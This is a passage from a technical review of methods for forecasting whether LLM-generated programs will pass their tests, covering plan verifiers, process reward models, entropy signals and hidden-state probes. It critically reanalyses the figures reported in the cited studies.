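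One plan runs the tasks from a queue ordered by duration. This ignores arrival times, so a task that arrives at time 1 and lasts 2 would run before a task that arrives at time 0 and lasts 5. A careful reader could find this error before any code exists. The other plan keeps a clock and, while tasks remain, runs the shortest task that has arrived and updates the time. The approach is sound, but the printed code never removes a finished task from the list, so its loop never ends. Everything the plan states is correct, but it doesn't mention removing tasks, and it could equally well have led to a program that removes them.

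Measuring how often plans and programs disagree requires many plans with independent judgments of their quality. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, collected 1,023 plans and programs from three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were 230 functions from real Python projects and 111 requests for new features on GitHub. Annotators judged whether each plan was correct.

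| Annotators' judgment of the plan | Program passes | Program fails | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 185 | 56 | 77% |
| Flawed | 25 | 757 | 3% |

These counts are from the paper's table. In the paper's text, the share of correct plans with failing code is 18.5%, but 56 of 241 is 23%.

On these figures, ranking the attempts by the annotators' judgments alone would give an AUC of 0.91, but the annotators had a large advantage over any verifier. They compared the plans with reference solutions, read the error messages from failed tests, and looked for the most important flaw in the plan behind each failed attempt. For DeepSeek-R1 on the function tasks, they judged all 70 plans behind passing code correct and all 160 plans behind failing code flawed. This perfect agreement would be hard to believe unless knowing the results influenced their judgments.

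More than half of the flaws (53.6%) come from the problem statement. In one task, the function must remove the trailing path separator from each string in a list, but the statement doesn't specify what to do with two separators in a row. A plan to "remove the trailing separator" fits a program that removes one and a program that removes both, and only one of those programs passes the tests. In another, the function must check for a module that the statement doesn't name. A verifier can't find these flaws by reading the prompt and the plan. At most, it could learn that a vague statement lowers the odds of success for every attempt.

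About 60% of the flaws in the reasoning itself are missed implicit requirements, such as boundary cases and exceptions. In one example, the program has to write a file and create any missing directories, but no step of the plan creates them. A verifier has to detect the gap and then estimate whether the generator will fill it when writing the code.

Checking plans on their own, the three language models detected only 0.6% to 9% of the flaws on the function tasks and 6% to 24% on the feature requests. Debates among the three raised the range to between 29% and 49%. The low detection rates fit the suspicion that verifiers overlook errors in prose, though many of these flaws are visible only with the reference solution. It is also unclear how often the models rejected sound plans. The paper reports a precision of 6.25% for DeepSeek-R1 on the function tasks. Together with the model's detection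 rate, that would imply about 210 false alarms, but there were only 70 sound plans to reject.

*ReCode* (2025) describes a similar gap between reasoning and implementation on LiveCodeBench problems. Code based on sound reasoning could fail because of a missing import, and code based on flawed reasoning could pass by luck. To build a benchmark of paired better and worse reasoning, *ReCode* sampled 50 attempts per problem. Attempts with a clear logical flaw in the reasoning and code that matched it were relatively scarce, and the final benchmark had 219 pairs. If failures usually began with a visible mistake in the plan, such pairs should have been easier to find.

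### How often code repairs a plan

A verifier that detects a flaw in a plan can still mispredict the outcome if the generator later repairs the flaw. This was rare in the counts from Zhang and colleagues, where only 25 of 782 flawed plans led to passing code. If that rate held generally, predicting failure after any flawed plan would nearly always be correct, so repairs could explain very little of the delay.

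The rate is probably higher on ordinary programming exercises. The tasks in that study were hard, with an overall pass rate of 21%, and annotators who know that a program failed are more likely to call its plan flawed. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found a much weaker connection between reasoning and results. The rank correlation between incomplete reasoning and failure was 0.22 in magnitude on hard problems and 0.10 on standard ones, compared with 0.77 for flawed plans and failing programs in the table above. The two studies graded different properties of the reasoning, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the stronger connection is partly due to hindsight.

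### Few intermediate results to check

In mathematics, a reader can often check a step by itself. For example, "17 × 3 = 51" is correct whatever comes next. But a step in a plan for a program, such as "Keep track of the current maximum", can't be judged right or wrong until the reader knows what the program does with that maximum. *CodePRM* (Li, Dai et al., 2025) gives this as a reason why process reward models are harder to build for code. Steps in mathematics often contain partial results, which make it easier to trace a wrong answer back to its source. Plans for programs describe algorithms, workflow and data structures, and a failed test doesn't show which sentence of the plan was wrong.

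The same difference appears in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), which breaks problems into milestones that can be checked separately. In mathematics, a milestone is a sub-question with a known answer. For LiveCodeBench, milestones had to be code to be checkable, so each one is a helper function with a signature, a description, at least two tests and a reference implementation.

The contrast with mathematics is limited, because judging whether the steps so far are correct, which partial results make easier, isn't the same as predicting success. In the TPPO study of mathematics solutions, critics could see all the partial results but still tracked the rises and falls in the success rate barely better than chance.

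### CodePRM: judging the plan with the program in view

Li and colleagues conclude that a verifier should judge a plan together with the code that came out of it. Their method builds a tree for each problem, starting from the problem statement. A generator proposes several first steps of a plan, then several continuations of each, and at various points writes a program from the plan so far. Each program runs on two sets of tests: public ones, whose results the verifier may later see, and private ones that decide whether the program is correct. The label of a plan step is then

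label(step) = average share of private tests passed, over all programs that descend from the step.

This average pass rate is different from the success probability. In the paper's illustration, six programs that descend from one step pass 96%, 86%, 100%, 52%, 0% and 10% of their tests, which gives the step a label of 0.57. Only one of the six passes every test, so the estimated success probability is 1/6, or 0.17. The label also depends on which branches the search explored. If the search spent more attempts on promising continuations, the average will be higher than for ordinary samples from the same step.

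Li and colleagues prefer to label a plan with the share of tests its programs pass. A plan whose programs all pass more than 90% of the tests is useful even if none is fully correct, but a 0/1 label would score it 0. In their comparison, training on the share of tests passed raised the average share that the final programs passed, while the number of problems solved completely was about the same with either label.

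The verifier is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with a value head, trained with squared error on 600 APPS problems. It takes the problem, the plan, the finished program and the feedback from the public tests, including error messages, and outputs one score for each step of the plan.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a verifier the usual way for mathematics, with 0/1 labels and without the program or the test feedback. Although its input included the whole plan, it did no better than random choice when choosing among up to 16 attempts. This is the most direct evidence that plans are hard to judge. The different labels are unlikely to explain this result, since they made very little difference to the number of problems solved when the verifier had the feedback.

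The result has three possible explanations. The verifier may have overlooked errors in the plans, 600 problems may have been too few to learn from, or a generator's 16 plans for one problem may be so similar that they have almost the same chance of success. In the last case, even a verifier that judged plans perfectly would gain almost nothing by choosing among them. In the earlier example with two plans for finding a pair of numbers, judging the plans perfectly would raise the success rate from 50% to 80%. Finding out whether real plans differ that much would require generating several dozen programs from each plan and comparing their pass rates. The trees already contain several programs for many of the plan steps, so part of this data exists.

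The verifier chose much better when its input included the program and the test feedback. The table shows how many of 100 APPS problems at each level GPT-4o-mini solved on its own and with a verifier choosing one of 16 attempts. Math-Shepherd is a verifier for mathematics, and the two Skywork models are meant for both mathematics and code.

| Choice of program | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
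|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 35 | 29 | 16 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 37 | 37 | 21 |
| Skywork-PRM, 1.5B | 38 | 37 | 21 |
| Skywork-PRM, 7B | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| CodePRM, 7B | 54 | 52 | 23 |

The lead is large at the two easier levels. At the competition level, the lead over the smaller Skywork model is two problems, which could easily be chance.

CodePRM is given each program's results on the public tests, which the methods it is compared with lack. A program that fails a public test is almost certainly wrong, and avoiding such programs requires no understanding of the plan. The fairest baseline would be a rule that picks any program that passes the public tests. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini and the untrained Qwen model as judges, which gives some indirect evidence of how much the feedback helps. Both chose clearly better when given the program and the feedback, though not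 as well as CodePRM. Training therefore helps, but a good part of the improvement comes from the feedback.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether CodePRM recognises bad steps in a plan. The generator searches through plans and writes a program for each. When a program fails a public test, a verifier picks the plan step with the lowest score, and the generator rewrites that step using the error message. The table gives the average share of private tests that the final programs passed. It also includes a variant in which the generator rewrites every step that scores below a fixed threshold.

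| Rule and verifier | Introductory (%) | Interview (%) | Competition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the lowest step, GPT-4o-mini | 74.1 | 76.4 | 43.5 |
| Rewrite the lowest step, CodePRM | 76.4 | 76.3 | 42.5 |
| Rewrite all low steps, GPT-4o-mini | 75.5 | 77.6 | 39.8 |
| Rewrite all low steps, CodePRM | 77.2 | 76.3 | 48.2 |

When the task was to find the single worst step, the trained verifier had no clear advantage over a general-purpose model. Its only large lead was on competition problems with the second rule, where GPT-4o-mini may have made the generator rewrite steps that were fine. With CodePRM and that rule, the whole system solved 62, 57 and 29 problems at the three levels, out of 100 at each level. RethinkMCTS, an earlier search method that also rewrites plan steps, solved 59, 49 and 28.

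Zhang and colleagues argue in the FunPRM paper that CodePRM isn't a process reward model by the standard definition, because it needs test feedback and so can't score a partial program that won't yet run. They also left it out of their comparisons because such methods repeatedly generate and run code and rely on public tests that some benchmarks don't consistently supply.

CodePRM cannot forecast whether a plan will work early enough to save computing time. Before it can score a plan, the generator has to write a program from the plan and run it, which amounts to sampling one completion. The verifier can still help decide which part of the plan to rewrite.

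### Early code may be no easier

If early forecasts fail because the generator starts with prose, they should work better when it starts with code. An experiment by Liu and colleagues provides a rough test. They gave several models the same tasks with two prompts, one for pseudocode followed by a program and one for a program alone. The tasks were 210 hard Python problems and 298 problems from BigCodeBench. They measured how uncertain the model was over the first 30–40% of its output and checked whether this predicted failure.

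One of their two measures is entropy,

H = −sum over tokens t of p(t) × log₂ p(t),

where p(t) is the probability of t as the next token. It is 0 when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The other measure is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, which is small when the model is undecided.

Neither measure predicted failure well. The paper's text gives an AUC of about 0.55 to 0.60, but its table lists values from 0.43 to 0.48. Values below 0.5 mean that failed attempts began with slightly less uncertainty than successful ones, and reversing the score would give AUCs of 0.52 to 0.57. None of the correlations in the table is statistically significant, although Liu and colleagues formally reject the hypothesis of no association. A regression combining several measures reached an AUC of 0.66 to 0.69, though part of that may come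 from recognising hard tasks.

The results were similar with and without prior reasoning. For attempts with reasoning, it also made little difference whether the measurement covered all the early text or only the early code. This weakens the claim that plans cause the delay, since the opening of a program written without a plan was about as uninformative as the opening of an attempt with one. Perhaps both are uninformative because most of the decisions that can break a program have yet to be made.

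Token uncertainty is a poor substitute for a verifier because a model can be confident about the wrong algorithm. The Qwen model in this study often began with stable, confident text even when its solution was wrong. A trained verifier might find errors in early code that don't affect the entropy. To test whether plans make attempts harder to judge early, one could train the same kind of verifier on attempts with plans and on attempts without them, then compare how well the two verifiers rank attempts at the same problem after equal amounts of computing time.

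Where the uncertainty appears depends on whether the model reasons first. Without reasoning, the first sharp rise usually came within the first 10% of the tokens. With reasoning, it could come almost anywhere, often near the switch from prose to code or the first structural keyword in the code, such as "for" or "if". This fits the idea that a plan postpones some of the choices that shape the program. If so, a verifier that scores a plan does so before the generator has made decisions that, without a plan, it would have made in its first few lines. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the uncertain tokens changed the chance of success, and many trivial choices also arise at the start of a code block.

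### Long reasoning traces

In newer reasoning models, the line between plan and code is less clear. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Qwen3-32B to write a function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. The model produced 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line answer. It spent 1,541 of them drafting code and 2,923 revising it, and the complete function was already there 211 tokens before the reasoning ended. A verifier for such a model can examine draft code before the final answer, and could in principle run it.

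Huang and colleagues tested how much of the reasoning a correct answer needs. They cut off reasoning traces at fixed points and had Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, write the program from what was left. Keeping only the first half caused no statistically significant drop in the pass rate, whichever of the four models had written the traces.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reasoning added little. On HumanEval Pro, a harder, 164-problem version of HumanEval, Qwen3-32B solved 71.1% of problems without reasoning. It solved 72.0% when given the first quarter of its own reasoning traces, 74.2% with the first half, 76.2% with the first three quarters and 76.8% with the full traces. About half of the benefit came from the first half of the trace, so there is no sign that the important decisions are concentrated at the start. A difference of two or three points is also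 only three to five problems, which is too small for this benchmark to detect reliably.

The average pass rate can stay the same while individual attempts still pass or fail, so even a completely flat line would not show that a verifier can predict the result halfway through. Huang and colleagues also tried cutting each trace shortly after the first complete function appeared. This removed between 31% and 46% of the reasoning on the code-generation tasks, and it lowered the pass rate for some models and raised it for others. A full draft therefore doesn't always determine whether the final program passes, at least when another model writes it.

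Late reasoning seems to matter more on hard problems. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, shortening the reasoning by 10–30% preserved performance on standard tasks but significantly reduced it on hard ones. An early forecast would save the most computing time on hard problems, but their outcomes may also depend least on the early text.

The newest models may write out less of their plans. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

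## What the generator's internal states reveal in advance

The forecasts described so far are based on the text of an attempt. A generator also computes a hidden state at every token, which may contain information that never appears in the text. Anyone who runs the generator on their own hardware can record these states with almost no extra computation and train a classifier on them.

### A probe at the end of the prompt

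The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which, like a value head, turns a weighted sum of the hidden state into a probability. Groeneveld and colleagues also trained 12 layers below their value head, so their verifiers could learn new ways of processing code. Training a probe doesn't change the generator, so the probe can use only what the generator already computes. If the probe predicts well, the hidden state contains the information, but the generator may not use it.

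Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether Qwen3-4B's hidden states can predict, before it generates anything, whether its program will pass. The model wrote one program for each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and 40.1% passed. Di Cicco recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and trained probes on 80% of the tasks to predict whether the programs for the rest would pass. The average AUC over 50 random splits was 0.881.

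Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, so the probe might have been measuring length. To check, Di Cicco used linear fits to predict each of the 2,560 numbers in the state from prompt length, subtracted the predictions and trained new probes on what remained. The AUC fell only to 0.842. But length is just one superficial property of a problem statement, and the statement's vocabulary may predict the problem's difficulty better.

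*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compares its probes with a linear classifier fitted to counts of the words in the prompt, with rare words given more weight. Both predict whether at least one of five programs will pass. On LiveCodeBench, probes at the end of the prompt reached AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90 for two Qwen coding models, while the word counts reached 0.86 and 0.84. For a third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the word counts were slightly ahead, at 0.83 to 0.81. The paper's summary says that probes substantially outperform such baselines. That fits its mathematics results much better than its code results, where word counts predict almost as well as the probes or slightly better.

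The probes also did worse on models that reason for longer. For gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, the probe's AUC on mathematics fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. This may be because longer reasoning leaves more to be decided after the prompt. But a small neural network trained on the same states still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may still be present but harder for a linear probe to extract. On code, the probe's AUC showed no clear trend, at 0.71 for low effort, 0.67 for medium and 0.69 for high.

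### Why this probe cannot rank attempts

Before the generator samples its first token, its hidden state depends only on the prompt. All attempts at a problem therefore share the same state, and any probe must give them the same score. Since ties count half, the AUC among attempts at one problem is exactly 0.5. At best, the probe outputs the probability that an attempt at the problem will pass. In the example with two plans, it would give a score of 0.5 both to the attempts that will sort the list and to those that won't.

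A useless ranking within each problem is compatible with an excellent AUC across problems. Suppose again that a generator solves half of its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and score every attempt with its problem's pass rate. A randomly chosen success comes from an easy problem with probability 0.9, and a randomly chosen failure comes from a hard one with probability 0.9. The success has the higher score in 81% of pairs and the same score in 18%, so

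AUC = 0.81 + 0.18 / 2 = 0.90.

Di Cicco's result is of this kind. With one attempt per task, the experiment contains no two attempts at the same problem to compare.

This explains why a simple probe can do so well before any code exists, even though the verifiers trained by Groeneveld and colleagues needed half of each attempt to beat guessing. Knowing a problem's pass rate doesn't help on their balanced test data, but it should have helped from the first token on their unbalanced data. If it did not, one reason may be that they excluded every problem their generator never solved. Di Cicco kept such problems, and identifying them is probably the easiest part of the task.

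### Before and after the code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, measured both kinds of signal with the same type of probe. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each wrote ten programs per problem for LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. The researchers trained one probe on the state at the last prompt token and another on the state at the last token of the code. A third probe used a separate pass in which the model was given the problem and the program and asked whether the program was correct. The table shows averages over the three languages, with each probe trained and tested on problems in the same language.

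| Generator and position of the probe | AUC, all programs together | AUC within a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, last prompt token | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder, last code token | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Coder, judging pass | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss, last prompt token | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss, last code token | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| gpt-oss, judging pass | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the finished program adds 0.004 to the overall AUC. Anyone who looked only at that column would conclude that the probe can judge a program before the model has written it. The second column shows that it has only estimated how hard the problem is. (Identical states should give exactly 0.5 within a problem. The small deviations probably come from rounding differences between runs or from the handling of ties.)

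The overall AUC doesn't show this because hardly any of its comparisons are between attempts at the same problem. One of the study's LiveCodeBench test sets has 1,646 programs for 208 problems, and fewer than 1% of the possible pairs of a passing and a failing program are for the same problem.

The results for gpt-oss are better. A probe on its state at the end of the code ranks attempts at the same problem with an AUC of 0.781, so a generator's states can contain information about an individual program. When Campos and colleagues tested the probe on a programming language it had not been trained on, the within-problem AUC fell to 0.623, almost the same as the 0.627 for Qwen3-Coder. Much of what the probe had learned about gpt-oss's programs was apparently specific to one language.

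### New languages and benchmarks

A probe is most useful where nobody has test results yet, which usually means on problems unlike its training data. Campos and colleagues compared six predictors under such changes:

- the model's own probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the program is correct;
- a probe on the hidden state in the judging pass;
- the main direction along which the states of passing and failing programs differ;
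- a probe restricted to a six-dimensional part of the state that controls the yes-or-no answer, in the sense that swapping this part between two inputs swaps the answers;
- a test of how strongly that part imposes its answer when copied into other inputs;
- the agreement among several sampled programs, measured by how close together their final states lie.

When the language changed, the ordinary probe's overall AUC fell from 0.878 to 0.790 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.859 to 0.693 for gpt-oss. The AUC of the model's own "yes" probability, which needs no training, barely changed, going from 0.759 to 0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and from 0.696 to 0.691 for gpt-oss. For gpt-oss, no trained method was significantly better than this probability in a new language. For Qwen3-Coder, three trained methods still outperformed it by about 0.05.

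Predictors of whether a program passes also transferred between benchmarks. With Qwen3-Coder, predictors trained on LiveCodeBench reached AUCs of 0.58 to 0.66 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.59 to 0.69 of predictors trained on BigCodeBench itself, so the low figures mostly reflect how hard BigCodeBench is to predict. Predictors trained on BigCodeBench reached 0.70 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench.

This transfer came largely from recognising hard problems. In a new language, every method that scores individual programs had a within-problem AUC of 0.58 to 0.64 with both models, compared with an overall AUC of 0.67 to 0.81. Campos and colleagues conclude that such predictors suit "triage rather than selection", meaning they help decide which problems need checking but not which of several programs to keep.

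Agreement among samples can't rank programs within a problem, because it gives one score per problem. It was also an erratic measure of difficulty, apparently because a model can write much the same wrong program several times. For Qwen3-Coder, its AUC for predicting whether at least half of the sampled programs would pass was 0.66 on BigCodeBench and 0.50 on LiveCodeBench.

The study also tested predictors of whether the model's yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. For Qwen3-Coder, the six-dimensional probe kept an AUC of 0.73 in a new language, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary probe. This advantage did not extend to gpt-oss, and none of the predictors transferred reliably between benchmarks.

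### Directions that separate correct from incorrect programs

Comparing only programs for the same task removes the difficulty of the problem from the signal. In *Do LLMs Trust the Code They Write?*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) took the difference between the hidden states at the end of a correct and an incorrect program for the same task. They repeated this for several tasks and extracted the main direction in which the differences vary. They then scored a new program by how far its state lies along this direction.

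The test was to pick the correct program out of four, using four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On BigCodeBench, using the direction succeeded on 50% to 56% of tasks. Asking the models for their confidence succeeded on at most 41%, and choosing the program with the highest average token probability succeeded on 5% to 6%.

A score that does so much worse than the 25% expected from guessing must be responding to something systematic. In this test, the correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, and the three incorrect ones were attempts by other language models. The reference solutions evidently look unusual to a language model. A direction fitted on the same kind of pairs could therefore partly distinguish reference solutions from generated code, whether or not the code is correct.

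Ranking a model's own samples avoids this confound, but the gains were smaller. On HumanEval, the program that Mistral's direction ranked first out of ten passed on 41.3% of tasks, compared with 38.0% for a random pick. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues report that only a few such comparisons were statistically significant.

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the one-in-four test with 576 combinations of model, benchmark, training data and method. Taking the difference between the average correct state and the average incorrect state worked better than the original method on both benchmarks. No other choice was best in every case. On BigCodeBench, with a neutral prompt, averaging the states over the whole program gave 71% to 77%, while the last token alone gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token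 was better, with 65% to 75% against 50% to 64%.

They also built pairs that differ by a single fault. They made one small change to a reference solution, such as replacing "==" with "!=", and kept the result if it failed the tests. They expected these pairs to give a purer direction. The table shows how often directions from different training pairs picked the correct program out of four, averaged over the other choices. MBPP+ is a collection of beginner-level Python problems.

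| Source of the training pairs | BigCodeBench (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks from the same benchmark | 56.7 | 52.8 |
| MBPP+ | 35.2 | 44.4 |
| Tasks and programs written by a language model | 21.5 | 42.6 |
| Single-fault pairs from the same benchmark | 19.6 | 47.6 |

The single-fault direction distinguished programs from copies with a single fault in 83.3% of new pairs on BigCodeBench, but it picked the correct program from independent attempts less often than chance. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues conclude that distinguishing a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging independent attempts.

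The result is also consistent with the suspicion about reference solutions. Both programs in a single-fault pair come from the same reference solution, so a direction fitted on such pairs can't capture the difference between reference and generated code. If that difference accounted for much of the 56.7% on BigCodeBench, removing it should cause a collapse like this one. A variant of the experiment that added faulty programs rewritten by a language model gave nearly the same result, which weakens this explanation, although the rewritten programs may keep much of the original's style. On HumanEval, the loss was only 5 points, which suggests that more of the signal there concerns correctness.

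### Probabilities for single lines

*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) estimates the probability that each line or token of a program will need editing. These estimates can show a programmer which lines to check, which a forecast for the whole program can't do. GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote programs for 1,775 problems. When a program failed, two stronger models, given the failing tests and any available reference solution, tried to repair it with as few changes as possible. The study labeled the lines and tokens changed by the smallest successful repair as wrong and the rest as right.

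The main measure is the Brier skill score,

1 − (mean squared error of the probabilities) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of lines that the repairs leave unchanged. Always stating p gives a score of 0, and perfect foresight gives 1. For GPT-4o's programs, a probe on the states of a small Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.17, with an AUC of 0.76. GPT-4o's own token probabilities scored −0.34, with an AUC of 0.61.

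Gros and Devanbu compared two probes on programs written by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One probe used the generator's own states, and the other used the states of a model with a fourteenth of the parameters, given the same code. Their AUCs for lines were 0.83 and 0.82, so the smaller model could get almost everything the probe found in the generator's states from the text alone.

These figures come from four problem collections mixed together. GPT-4o's programs passed on 85% of the problems in the easiest collection and 24% in the hardest, so recognising which collection a problem comes from helps predict whether a line needs editing. When the researchers trained on three collections and tested on the fourth, the AUC for lines ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. In nine of the sixteen tests, the predicted probabilities were less accurate than always predicting the average. The probabilities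 can be corrected with some data from the new collection, but for code from real GitHub projects the skill score was still at most 0.08.

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of coding errors in how a model's internal features influence one another. For each line of code, the method approximates parts of the network with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then builds a graph of how strongly the active features affect each other and the next token. A classifier receives summary statistics of this graph, such as the number of active features and the density of connections. The generator was Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and the tasks were short programming exercises.

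The graph-based method detected incorrect lines with an AUC of 0.80 in Python, 0.68 in Java and 0.72 in C++. Scores based on output probabilities had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.58. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary linear probe, so it is unclear whether the compute-heavy graphs improve on one. GPT-4o labeled each line, and its labels may differ from what tests would show.

The classifier had an AUC between 0.53 and 0.62 when trained on one language and applied to another. Values this close to 0.5, which is chance level, support a much weaker claim than the one made by He and colleagues, who describe the result as robust generalisation and infer that there are universal signs of error.

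### Signals in the first steps of reasoning

None of these experiments on code tested a probe partway through a plan, but two studies did something similar with other tasks. One, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), used competition mathematics. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's state after the first reasoning step predicted with an AUC of 0.787 whether the final answer would be correct. A classifier based on word counts in that step reached 0.590. The paper concludes that the model detects its errors internally but does not reveal them in its text.

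The comparison was across problems, though, and the hidden state depends on the problem statement as well as the first step, while the word counts covered only the first step. A probe that detected problem difficulty would produce the same gap. Lugoloobi and colleagues found AUCs between 0.68 and 0.85 on mathematics with other Qwen models before the first step began, so the first step may have added little.

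Yuan and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, but the scores appear to come from complete solutions rather than first steps. Between 13 and 24 problems per model had both kinds of solution. Wrong solutions had higher error scores by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations, except in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where correct solutions scored slightly higher. If the scores are normally distributed, those differences correspond to AUCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. When the probe chose one of twelve solutions, it was right 62% of the time with the 3-billion-parameter model and 70% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 56% and 72% for random picks.

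*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) provides the better evidence for an early signal. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token, which gives a probe several states to use. In a synthetic logic task, the model had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin used the states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded attempts that had stated an answer by then.

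On the first set of questions, the probe's AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Question difficulty explained much of that lead. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the probe's AUC was 0.683, compared with 0.681 for token probabilities combined with simple facts such as the question's length and the number of proof steps needed.

Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%). Question difficulty can't explain this, so the first 48 tokens contained some information about whether that particular attempt would be correct.

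The visible text was about as informative as the internal states. A word-count classifier given the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned language model ranked 72%. The probe may also mainly detect that the model is about to answer too quickly. In most pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the correct one. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came first and in 52% of the rest.

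In two other settings, the probe did not clearly do better than guessing. On school mathematics, it ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly. With another version of the same looped model, it ranked 57% of 102 logic pairs correctly.

A similar test for code would record the states after 50, 100 and 200 tokens of a plan, compare passing and failing attempts at the same problem, and give a text classifier the same tokens. Qwen3-Coder's states may carry little early signal, because even at the last token of the code, a linear probe ranked attempts at the same problem with an AUC of only 0.62. An early signal is more plausible for gpt-oss, at least in a language the probe was trained on, because the AUC rose from 0.52 at the prompt to 0.78 at the end of the code.

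## Choosing, stopping and steering programs with the estimates

A success estimate can help choose among finished attempts, stop weak attempts early, or steer the generator while it writes. Choosing needs a score only after the last token, while steering may need one at every token. Verifiers for code do little better than guessing in the first half of an attempt, so choosing among finished attempts should be the most dependable use.

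### Choosing among finished programs

Groeneveld and colleagues had their verifiers choose among Phi-4-mini's attempts in two ways. In one test, the verifier kept the best of three programs. In the other, it kept three of ten, and the problem counted as solved if at least one of the three passed.

| Verifier | Training data | Best one of three (%) | Best three of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | none | 45 | 65 |
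| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | balanced | 50 | 73 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | unbalanced | 52 | 72 |
| Phi-4, 14B | balanced | 55 | 77 |
| Phi-4, 14B | unbalanced | 54 | 78 |
| Perfect choice | none | 65 | 84 |

The paper's headline improvement of "over 20%" is relative. The increase from 45 to 55 is 22%, or 10 percentage points, and the increase from 65 to 78 is 20%, or 13 points. The best verifier closes half the gap between a random and a perfect pick when it keeps one program of three, and about two-thirds of the gap when it keeps three of ten. Keeping three is easier because two of the picks can be wrong, and it suits cases where a person or a slow test suite will examine the programs kept.

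The 65% ceiling also suggests that pass rates vary widely between problems. If every problem had a pass rate of 45%, three independent attempts would include a passing one 1 − 0.55³ = 83% of the time. Part of the gap between 83% and 65% may come from attempts that share an opening and fail together, but much of it probably comes from problems that Phi-4-mini almost always or almost never solves, where no verifier can make much difference.

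The case of two attempts shows how much a given ranking ability is worth. Let p be the problem's pass rate and A the AUC among attempts at that problem. Both attempts pass with probability p². Exactly one passes with probability 2p(1 − p), and the verifier then picks it with probability A. The gain over a random pick is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p)A − p = p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

Campos and colleagues measured A = 0.62 for a probe at the end of Qwen3-Coder's programs. With that value, the gain is 6 points at p = 0.5 and about 2 points at p = 0.1. A perfect verifier would gain 25 and 9 points, respectively.

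None of these figures includes the verifier's computation. Reading a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing one with a model of the same size, so the 14B verifier uses nearly four times as much per token as the 3.8B generator, although it can process a whole program in parallel. When good tests are available, it is better to use that computation to generate more programs and test them all. A verifier is most useful for choosing between programs when tests are missing or slow.

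FunPRM gained less when choosing among o4-mini's programs, and CodePRM's larger gains depended partly on test feedback.

### Verifiers trained on mathematics

Researchers have far more step labels for mathematics than for code, so a verifier trained on mathematics would be useful if it could also judge programs. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a verifier trained on mathematics with one trained on programming problems, both starting from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each verifier chose one of eight programs per problem, or one of four when the programs came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The table gives the pass rates of a single attempt and of each verifier's choice. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add more tests to the older benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP.

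| Generator | HumanEval+ (%) | MBPP+ (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | BigCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.1 / 86.0 / 84.2 | 72.2 / 77.3 / 78.6 | 14.2 / 22.6 / 18.7 | 49.0 / 54.2 / 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 82.9 / 91.5 / 89.0 | 77.0 / 78.8 / 78.4 | 25.8 / 30.3 / 29.7 | 57.5 / 60.1 / 60.1 |
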